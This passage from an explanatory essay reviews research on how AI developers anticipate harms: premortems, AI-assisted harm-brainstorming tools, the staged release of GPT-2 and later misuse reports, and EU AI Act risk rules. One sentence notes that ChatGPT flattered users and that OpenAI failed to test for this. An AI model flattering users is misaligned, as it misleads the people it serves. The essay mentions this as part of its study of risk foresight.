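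The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at naming the potentially catastrophic risks that people had missed in the real project. This comparison with the real project is the best evidence that a premortem produces better lists as well as longer ones, but it comes from only about twenty teams, none of which was building an AI system.

Finding a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people also blamed more of the imagined failure on bad luck and other things they couldn't control, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. They worked alone,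 so a team with a manager might do better. Still, a developer could easily blame an imagined failure on hackers and careless users, much as some NeurIPS authors left the consequences of their work to engineers.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, with 68 members in total, at the start of year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their games might fail and 16.7 remedies. One common reason was that a game was too complex, but few teams scaled theirs back.

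EFCOG, an association of contractors at US government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the technique favourably. The review team was assessing its own industry's practice and had no randomly chosen comparison group.

### Showing developers possible harms

A premortem draws on what its participants already know. A language model can add examples they may not have thought of. AHA!, an early tool of this kind, takes a planned use of an AI system, lists the people it could affect and generates short descriptions of how each might be harmed. For the clinic's model, it could describe a patient who writes in poor English, or a nurse whom a family blames for a message she never saw.

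Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) report in *FARSIGHT* that AHA!'s developers evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers. These researchers look for harms as part of their job, so their opinions can't show whether AHA! would help an ordinary developer.

Wang and colleagues, then at Google, built Farsight for people who create AI applications by writing prompts. They first spoke to ten Google employees who did this. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harm while writing a prompt, but none of the other six did.

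Farsight runs beside the window where a developer writes a prompt. It turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then shows news reports from the AI Incident Database with similar embeddings. A language model also suggests ways people might use the application, whom each use could affect and how it might harm them. The developer can edit these suggestions and ask for more. A lighter version, Farsight Lite, suggests only one directly affected group for each use.

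Wang and colleagues tested the two versions with 42 people at Google. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that a feature for shortening emails could cause. They then looked for harms from a program that detects toxic text. For this task, fourteen people used Farsight, fourteen used the lighter version, and fourteen used a written guide that combined a Microsoft exercise with a list of harm categories. Finally, everyone spent up to ten minutes listing harms from a feature that summarises articles, this time without a tool.

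In the last task, Farsight users listed an average of 2.42 more harms than in the first, and users of the lighter version listed 3.00 more. People who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. The first and last tasks were very similar, so practice could have helped, but the guide group had the same practice and didn't improve. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some of its readers, which would make Farsight look better by comparison. Everyone finished within a single session of 60 or 90 minutes, so the study did not test whether the improvement would last until the next project.

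Before using Farsight, most participants began by thinking of technical failures, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more of them began with who would use the feature and what for. For example, Farsight suggested that a personnel department might run the toxicity detector on job applicants. From this, one participant worked out that the detector might wrongly reject more applicants from under-represented groups and so damage the company's efforts to hire them.

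Seven people with experience in responsible AI then rated the likelihood and severity of the harms. Four of the raters had co-written the paper, but none knew which tool a participant had used. The average ratings didn't change significantly, and Wang and colleagues concluded that participants had found more harms of the same quality.

The ratings are too unreliable to establish that. Three people rated each harm, and Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this inconsistent could hide a real improvement or a real decline. An average is also a poor measure of success here, because adding one fatal scenario to nine trivial ones barely changes it, even though the fatal scenario may be the only one the team needed.

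Participants disagreed even about what counts as harm. One possible harm the language model generated for a mathematics tutoring app was that students who don't use it might feel left behind. Some participants considered this important, but others saw no reason to blame an app for its effect on people who weren't using it.

While using Farsight or its lighter version, people listed about four more harms than with the guide. But a language model had written many of those harms, and participants only had to select the ones they agreed with. The lists they wrote afterwards without a tool are better evidence of what they had learned.

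### Stories about a developer's own product

Nahar and colleagues suspected that people who volunteer to test such tools already care about harm, so they advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation in general. They received 291 responses and filtered out people with a strong interest in responsible AI, though a few still got through. The final experiment had 29 participants, who examined their own projects.

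The researchers wanted to surprise people who had stopped paying attention to familiar examples of biased algorithms. They built a program that uses a language model to write what they call sticky stories. It pairs types of harm with people who could be affected, including some the developer is unlikely to think of. It writes a story for each pair, then rewrites the stories to make them less predictable. It groups similar stories and picks from the smallest groups, where the unusual ones are. Finally, it adds concrete detail and selects the two most severe stories.

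In one of these stories, a program schedules lift repairs. Only one employee, David, uses a building's accessible lift. Because the lift makes so few trips, the program keeps postponing its repairs, and one day the lift traps David for hours.

Each participant looked for harms twice, using two questions from Microsoft's assessment guide. One was about the fair distribution of resources and opportunities, and the other about output that stereotypes, demeans or ignores people. Everyone worked without stories the first time. The second time, some read two sticky stories, and the rest read two ordinary stories of about the same length that a language model had written from a single prompt.

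| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The sticky-story group spent twice as long on the second task as the other group, although the paper's introduction gives the increase as "10 times more". It also found about four and a half times as many new categories. That ratio overstates the difference, because the group had found fewer categories in the first task and so had more left to find. Over both tasks, participants averaged about 2.2 categories with sticky stories and 1.5 with ordinary ones. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the first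 task.

The task without stories always came first, so practice could explain part of any improvement on the second task. Comparing the two kinds of story avoids this problem because both groups read their stories in the second task.

The results suggest that failures of imagination only partly explain why developers fail to foresee harm. Ordinary stories also gave people ideas, but many participants skimmed them. One asked whether they could just copy and paste a scenario, and another wrote that the harms were the ones already mentioned.

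A participant who worked on code generation said at the start that they didn't really believe in responsible AI. They spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. They called the sticky stories very implausible, but then admitted that their model could favour code written by English speakers. This person seems to have needed both a new idea and a reason to keep reading. The experiment can't show which quality of the stories made the difference, because the sticky ones were more surprising, severe and detailed.

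Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants to ask whether they had changed anything. Of the nine who replied, the six who had read sticky stories described changes such as collecting data from a wider range of people and checking labels more strictly. Of the other three, one had changed nothing and two gave vague answers or had only made plans. These are a few people's own accounts, and participants who had changed something may have been more willing to reply. Still, of the experiments with AI developers, this one came closest to finding out what they did afterwards.

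### Finding relevant incidents

Farsight's users rated its news reports lower than its other features, partly because the reports often had little to do with their prompts. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool meant to choose better reports. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection, and ranks them by relevance to a new product.

RiskLens first uses the language model GPT-4o to describe the product and each incident by eight features, such as the technology, the field of application and the type of user. It then calculates a score for each incident:

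score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β × text similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't. The β values are weights that Tang and colleagues estimated from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A shared technology adds the most to the total, with a weight of 1.18, followed by a shared field of application at 1.06.

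For Selzy, an email marketing product, a search by text similarity alone returned a report that Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. RiskLens returned one about researchers who got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The phishing report is more useful to a company whose customers send emails in bulk.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two methods on 246 pairs of incidents, and it favored RiskLens's choice in 86.2% of them. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings from which RiskLens learned its weights, so the test partly measured how well RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. One author judged 50 of the pairs, with a second author checking, and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This gives the result some support, though judges from outside the project would have been more convincing.

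The researchers also watched 21 people, including graduate students and researchers, use RiskLens. In response to the participants' comments, the team added 13 features, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and the preference for RiskLens rose to 91.4%. But the team also changed the judging criteria to reflect those comments, so the two percentages come from different tests.

These 21 people drew a plan for assessing a product's risks before using RiskLens and could revise it afterwards. On average, they rated the revised plans higher on all eleven scales, from clarity to rigour. There was no control group, and people who have just spent time improving a plan will usually think it has improved. One participant said that real incidents had made a judgment based on "gut feeling" easier to defend, but the judgment may not have become more accurate.

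A ranking of past incidents also can't include a harm that nobody has reported. In 2021, MegaSyn's developers would probably have found no case like their own in such a collection.

### What members of the public notice

Developers can also ask a product's future users about possible harms. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about failures of an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios based on reported incidents, covering 12 types of failure. In one, the user asks for recipes without nuts because a dinner guest has an allergy.

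The participants came up with a wide range of risks. Most knew about failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts. They were often unaware of failures that begin with earlier decisions, such as how a developer collects and uses data.

The respondents were members of the public, so the survey doesn't show what developers overlook. But it suggests a limit to what a team can learn by consulting users. The cook with the allergic guest can explain what a wrong recipe might do, but probably can't object to a decision about training data that nobody mentioned. The team has to describe such decisions before it asks users what could go wrong.

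### Whether help from AI narrows the search

A list written by a language model can also discourage people from thinking of anything else. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes four ways this could happen when a safety engineer checks an AI-written hazard analysis. The engineer may think only within the AI's categories. Checking the listed hazards may take up the time needed to look for missing ones. An engineer who thinks of a new hazard may doubt it because the AI didn't mention it. And managers who see the AI finish a draft in minutes may shorten the schedule.

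Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI would find 65%. If the AI's list had no effect on the engineer's thinking, the engineer would find 85% of the 35% that the AI missed, and together they would find about 95%.

Now suppose that the AI's categories leave the engineer with 80% of their ability to find missing hazards. Checking the list leaves 30% of that, self-doubt 70% of what remains, and the shorter schedule 60% of what is left after that. Multiplying these gives

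0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The engineer now finds only about 8.6% of the hazards the AI missed (0.10 × 0.85), and the total is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

The engineer would have found more alone. In Siddique's formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself before the arrangement matched the engineer working alone. (The paper gives 74%, which seems to be a mistake.)

Siddique calls these percentages illustrative, and none of them was measured. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the most extreme one. If each of the four effects left the engineer with 90% of their ability, the total would be about 85%, so the AI's help would still add almost nothing. A better AI would change the result, because the total can't fall below what the AI finds by itself.

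Siddique recommends other ways of dividing the work. If the engineer writes a list first and asks the AI what is missing, Siddique's model predicts that they will find 90% of the hazards. If people and the AI work separately and combine their lists, the model predicts 88%, but that figure assumes three human analysts, whereas the 68% assumes one. Writing one's own list first is sensible anyway, since it takes little effort and the AI can still add to the list.

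Siddique cites two measurements of related effects. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, help from AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't analysing hazards, and the experiment was in 2023, when AI was much weaker. In the other study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced for an STPA. This measured the quality of the AI's list, not the list's effect on the person reading it.

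The experiments with developers give mixed evidence. People who had used Farsight listed more harms on their own afterwards, which is the opposite of narrowing. But the AI's suggestions had been about a different product, so these people weren't checking an AI-written list for the product they were assessing. The participants who wanted to copy Nahar and colleagues' ordinary stories behaved much more as Siddique would predict. Neither experiment tested whether people who read AI suggestions missed harms they would have found unaided.

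Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis, which can have hazards of their own. They found, for example, that a tool might cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or send out a report that still contains known errors. Someone could also tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis. The researchers turned these findings into 29 rules for their own STPA tool. On adversarial tests, the 21 rules about how the tool writes an analysis raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

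Their tool also makes it harder for the language model to skip things. For every control action, it creates four blank spaces, one for each way an action can be unsafe. The model has to fill each space or explain why it doesn't apply. For the hiking-trail assistant, the model would have to address a flood warning that arrives too late. But the model also draws up the list of controllers. If it leaves out the park rangers, the tool creates no spaces for their decisions, and an engineer who trusts the completed form may not notice.

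Tetteh and colleagues tested what the models wrote, so their results don't show whether human analysts find more hazards with the tool. They also report that an earlier, more impressive result disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

### Likelihood and actual harm

Vivid stories may lead developers to overestimate unlikely harms. In 1977, the psychologist Lee Ross and three colleagues had people read case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. The readers knew that the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. People give much the same kind of explanation in a premortem. This helps when a team is too confident, but it could lead the team to spend a month preventing a very unlikely accident.

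Sticky stories increase this danger because the program that writes them selects for surprise and severity without estimating likelihood. None of the experiments compared developers' estimates of likelihood with how often the harms occurred. A team could use the stories only to find harms, then have someone who hasn't read them estimate likelihood from tests and incident records.

Like the studies of STPA and FMEA, the experiments with AI developers did not follow products after release. A study that did would have to be large. Suppose one product in ten causes a serious reported incident within a year, and a tool cuts that to one in twenty. Researchers would need about 430 products made with the tool and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

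A cheaper experiment could use a real project, as Gallop and Bischoff did. Researchers would describe an AI product as it was before release, such as the software that set home care hours in Arkansas, and see whether developers with a given tool were more likely than developers without it to name the harm that followed. The developers could not already know the case, and it could not be in the training data of any language model in the tool, which rules out most famous incidents. The experiment would test whether the tool helps developers foresee harm, but not whether it helps them prevent it, since a team can predict a problem and leave its plan unchanged, as most of the game developers did.

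## GPT-2 and whether feared misuse came about

Before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, its staff wrote down the harms they feared from it. Anyone can now compare their list with more than seven years of events, which is rarely possible with harms a team imagines in a meeting. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November, by which time it had found almost no misuse of the smaller versions.

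### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. In other attempts, it repeated itself, changed the subject or described fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a small version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to gain time for a discussion about publishing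 such work.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. The small version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Larger versions generally wrote better, so OpenAI could look for misuse of a weaker version before releasing a stronger one. In August, OpenAI still thought that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its plan for the full model.

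This was a weak test of the larger versions, since people may ignore a small model only because it writes too badly to be useful.

### Looking for people who might misuse it

Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers by skill and resources. Some had little of either, some could program well enough to build a spam tool, and some belonged to well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as government-sponsored groups. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and officials.

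People on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2. OpenAI thought the press coverage had prompted the discussion, so its warning may have given some of them the idea. The makers of MegaSyn later worried about the same risk. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. By November it considered the threat from less skilled attackers less immediate than it had first thought.

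Government-backed groups don't usually plan their operations on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it had neither the expertise nor the resources to track such groups.

### Could GPT-2 do it at all?

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three stages for judging whether people are likely to misuse an AI system in a particular way. Researchers ask whether the misuse is plausible, how well the system performs at it, and whether anyone is using the system that way. As with any test for harm, somebody has to think of the misuse before researchers can assess it.

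Researchers can show that a misuse is plausible by getting the system to do it, or something close to it, just once. They usually try this by red-teaming. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a better prompt or some extra training might have brought out the ability.

GPT-2 passed this stage for some of the feared uses. OpenAI had already trained it further on Amazon reviews, so that it could write a review with a chosen star rating. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute then trained four versions of it, one each on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists. They had each version complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is" about fifty times. The models quickly learned the vocabulary and most of the views of their sources. The white supremacist model once generated text calling for the destruction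 of Christianity, though, apparently because a source had set out its opponents' arguments in order to refute them.

OpenAI did not test all four fears. Jack Clark, who was its policy director in 2019 and defended the staged release in public, admits in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that OpenAI had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

### Could it do it well enough?

An attacker will use a system only if it is better, cheaper or easier than the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry therefore want researchers to measure a system's quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, and to compare it with existing tools and with people.

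Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain measured how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories. In their first survey, they chose the most readable stories from each version. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, about as often as a real *New York Times* article.

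The second survey was closer to automated propaganda because nobody picked out the best stories. Each version of GPT-2 wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean ship, and for each version, 200 people rated one story each. The average credibility scores, from the smallest version to the largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant. Many readers explained away mistakes if the story seemed plausible, although one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

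In its November announcement, OpenAI gave the small increase in credibility score, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. With the 774-million-parameter version already public, the full model probably added little risk. But a company could use the same argument to release a series of models, each only slightly more convincing than the last, until the total change was large. The company also needs to compare what a propagandist could do with each new model to what they could do without any of the models.

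Suppose a propagandist takes ten minutes to write a comment and one minute to decide whether a generated comment is usable. If half of GPT-2's comments are usable, each usable one takes two minutes, and the model saves 80% of the time. If only one in twenty is usable, each takes twenty minutes, and writing them by hand is faster. Someone also has to install the model first and perhaps train it further, which took programming skill in 2019. Spammers need even more reliability, because they can't check every message. Solaiman and colleagues thought GPT-2 could not yet produce convincing messages consistently without a lot of human supervision.

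| Feared use | Plausible? | Good enough to be worth using? | Observed by November 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news | Yes | Perhaps, since many readers found the stories credible | No strong evidence |
| Impersonation | OpenAI ran no experiment | Unknown | No strong evidence |
| Abusive or faked posts | Yes | Unknown, since nobody measured the effect on readers | No strong evidence |
| Spam and phishing | Probably | Probably not without supervision | Discussion only |

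### Did anyone do it?

At the last stage, researchers find out who is misusing the system, for what and how often. Developers can monitor users' requests, journalists and other investigators can look for public traces of misuse, and researchers can study collections of incidents. These methods may reveal unexpected kinds of misuse. Goldstein and Sastry recall that American analysts in the 1980s worried that publishing the source code of encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

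OpenAI could no longer use the most direct of these methods once people could download GPT-2, because it couldn't see what they typed into a model on their own computers. Investigators had to recognise the model's writing instead. OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate in tests in which half the texts came from GPT-2. Suppose one post in a hundred comes from GPT-2, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 generated ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so 84% of the posts it flagged would be by humans. OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to be used alone.

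Finding no misuse is strong evidence that there was none only if the search was thorough. Suppose there is a 30% chance, before any search, that someone is running a propaganda campaign with GPT-2. If a search that would detect 90% of such campaigns finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If the search would detect only 20%, the chance falls to about 26%. OpenAI's monitoring was probably quite good at finding amateurs who talked in public and poor at finding government agencies.

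### The objection to worst-case thinking

OpenAI had named four bad outcomes without estimating how likely any of them was. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier criticises this way of making decisions. He describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, which he says substitutes imagination for analysis.

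He gives four reasons why it leads to bad decisions. It involves weighing the possible harms of an action but not the benefits. It requires people who propose something to prove that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. It can support opposite conclusions, since planes that fly near volcanic ash may crash, but grounding them may make organs arrive too late for transplants. It also makes ignorance look like a reason to act, since people can fill any gap in their knowledge with something frightening.

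The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) offers a psychological explanation in *Probability Neglect*. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it is and give too little weight to its probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report two experiments that support this. In one, people who read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove the risk when it was ten times as large. In the other, people wanted the same payment for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock whether its probability was 1% or 100%.

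A team that has just imagined an election ruined by machine-written lies may make the same mistake, which can hold back useful work if the system turns out to be harmless. People used GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar, write poetry and make games, but they had to wait up to nine months for the best version. Researchers who wanted it earlier had to negotiate a legal agreement with OpenAI or use a restricted interface. The delay could also have slowed work on defences, since OpenAI found that detectors trained on text from a small version did worse on text from a larger one. OpenAI made this less of a problem in May by publishing samples from all four versions.

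Clark suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it. Two researchers at Brown University published their own version, partly to show that it could be done. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released its own text generator in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

### What the objection leaves standing

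Schneier's criticism applies to people who stop thinking once they have imagined the disaster. *The security mindset* (Schneier, 2008) recommends imagining how a system could fail, even outside security. A team can name the worst outcome first and judge its likelihood afterwards. OpenAI partly did this, since it spent the nine months looking for evidence and released the full model when it found little to support its fears. It would have had a better case for withholding the model in February if it had tested more of the four uses beforehand.

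A simple calculation takes both sides into account. Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to serious misuse, H the harm this would do, f the share of that harm that withholding the model would prevent, and C the cost of withholding it. Withholding is worthwhile if

p × f × H > C

Worst-case thinking in Schneier's sense treats the worst outcome as certain and ignores the downsides of the precaution. The weakest point in OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2 was probably how much misuse this would prevent. Other people needed only months to build similar models, so withholding this one could delay misuse but not prevent much of it. Clark cites an estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019, and calculates that by 2024 it would have cost about $250.

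But C was fairly low too. OpenAI delayed one model by nine months while it published smaller versions and shared the larger ones with selected researchers. It could end the delay at any time but could never undo a release, which is a good reason to wait and find out more when p is very uncertain. Sunstein also allows that people who can't assign probabilities at all may do well to focus on the worst case. The argument is weaker for precautions that are hard to undo. Clark warns that governments seldom give up powers once they have them, so a permanent licensing law would need much better evidence than a nine-month delay.

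Schneier adds that people who propose a change should have to justify it. This doesn't settle the case of GPT-2, because each side could call the other's proposal a change. AI researchers normally published their models, so for them the change was withholding one, while for everyone else it was a machine that could write fake news.

People also make the opposite mistake of neglecting possible disasters. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein considers this neglect as serious a problem as overreaction, and points out that reminding people of past disasters makes them more likely to protect themselves. OpenAI later made this kind of mistake when it failed to test ChatGPT for flattery.

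OpenAI's caution may explain the apparent lack of GPT-2 misuse before November 2019, but the full model has been freely available ever since. If the delay had been preventing widespread misuse, that misuse should have followed the release. According to Clark, it came far later and mostly involved much better systems. It is harder to rule out that people misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing.

### Misuse of later models

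By 2025 OpenAI was publishing regular reports on misuse of its models, which were all far stronger than GPT-2. One of these, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), described two operations that seemed to come from China. The people behind them had used, or tried to use, AI models to produce anti-American material and in connection with an apparent surveillance operation.

In June, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) presented ten cases, including spam comments apparently from the Philippines, fraudulent employment schemes, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. Schneier shared its summary in a Schneier on Security post, *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). This is consistent with his essay, which objected to acting on imagined threats, because the reported threats were documented. In October, OpenAI reported that it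 had banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams and several more covert influence operations.

The 2019 list had included faked posts, impersonation and phishing. But the people in these reports mostly added AI to operations they already knew how to run. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that they typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different steps. AI makes it easier to write the text for such an operation, but a scammer still has to find victims and get them to pay.

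These reports are good evidence that the misuse exists, but not of how common it is, because OpenAI can report only the misuse it catches. A ban also doesn't show how many people an operation fooled before OpenAI stopped it.

### Wrong or early?

Clark concluded that everything on the list happened, but later than he and his colleagues had expected and, at least by 2024, with less serious effects. They had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do, although few groups had its skills and money. Misuse became common only after simple interfaces let almost anyone use the models. Clark thought the most disruptive use so far was probably low-grade text published to make money, which nobody at OpenAI had put on the list. When he wrote this, he was at Anthropic and was using the case to argue against some proposals for regulating AI, but he was also criticising a decision he had helped make.

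The fear that people would misuse GPT-2 itself on a serious scale was probably wrong. Investigators could still check by looking for its writing in spam, fake reviews and known propaganda accounts from the months after November 2019, and for mentions of it in leaked messages between criminals. If a thorough search found almost nothing, that would count strongly against the fear, because OpenAI was no longer holding the model back during those months. If the search found a lot of misuse, that would mean OpenAI's monitoring had missed it and the fear had been right.

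The more general fear, that people would misuse text generators in these four ways, seems to have been early. But anyone whose prediction has failed can say that it will come true later, so a forecaster should state beforehand what has to change first. For example, OpenAI could have predicted in 2019 that criminals would start using text generators for phishing once nine in ten messages needed no editing and nobody needed to program. The fear would then have been early if misuse rose as models passed that point, and wrong if models went far beyond it and criminals still didn't bother. Clark's account of simple interfaces fits the first pattern, but he worked it out afterwards.

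To judge whether OpenAI also overestimated the severity, researchers would need to know how much money people lose to scams that use AI compared with similar scams that don't. Experiments can provide part of the answer. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters from supposed constituents to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered letters written by AI only a few percent less often than those written by people, so someone could probably use a language model to fake public opinion. Companies that train staff with fake phishing emails could include some written by AI and compare the results.

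When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it had much more evidence of what its model could do than OpenAI had for GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the model had discovered thousands of serious security flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while an earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave access to companies and organisations that could repair the flaws, so the delay had a practical use that OpenAI's had mostly lacked. The tests did not measure how many criminals would have used the model, and nobody could observe that while Anthropic was withholding it.

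## European rules and company frameworks that put harm analysis before testing

OpenAI chose to look for harm before it released GPT-2, and Anthropic did the same before it released Claude Mythos Preview. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to do this for some systems, although most of those companies don't have to comply yet.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk because they can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk examples, including software that marks exams, sorts job applications or scores people for credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

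### Article 9 and foreseeable misuse

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. The provider must then evaluate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, along with any that emerge after release, and take measures against them. It must repeat these steps throughout the system's life.

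The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, as specified in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. If a company's sales leaflet promises that the software will replace recruiters, that use is part of the intended purpose, even if the small print excludes it. The article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

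Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications so that a recruiter can read the most promising ones first. Even when used as intended, the software might rank people who took two years off for cancer treatment near the bottom. A foreseeable misuse, even if the instructions forbid it, is that a recruiter with 2,000 applications reads the top 50 and rejects the rest. The employer could also connect the software to another program that automatically rejects everyone below a certain score.

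The provider has to reduce these risks through the system's design as far as is technically feasible. It can then use controls, instructions and training only for the risk that remains. For example, the company could replace the ranking with a list of everyone who meets the job's requirements. If that change were feasible, a warning in the manual would not be enough. The provider must judge the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable, but Article 9 doesn't state how much risk is acceptable.

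Article 9 also requires tests before release, against metrics and probability thresholds the provider has set in advance. The company might decide that applicants with a career gap may be ranked in the bottom half at most five percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants without one. If the test shows a difference of nine points, the company can't then raise the limit to ten.

However, the thresholds only have to suit the intended purpose. A provider could set one for the quality of the ranking and never test what happens when recruiters read only the top 50. Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it would probably not cover the clinic that closes its telephone line because its chatbot works so well. The provider has to look for risks before it can choose measures, but the article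 does not require it to start with the worst outcome.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

Most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 9, should have applied from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law signed in July, postponed them. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
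| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

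Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could therefore sell it to private employers without ever doing an Article 9 analysis, while a rival that launches in mid-December would have to do one.

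The new ban on sexual images requires companies that release image generators in Europe to consider how people could misuse them. It covers generators that were not intended to make such images if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider also has to consider how users could get around the safeguards without major technical changes.

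### The Code of Practice

Large language models don't fit Article 9 well because they have no single intended purpose, which also made Codex hard for Khlaaf to rate. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, whose dangers it calls systemic risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

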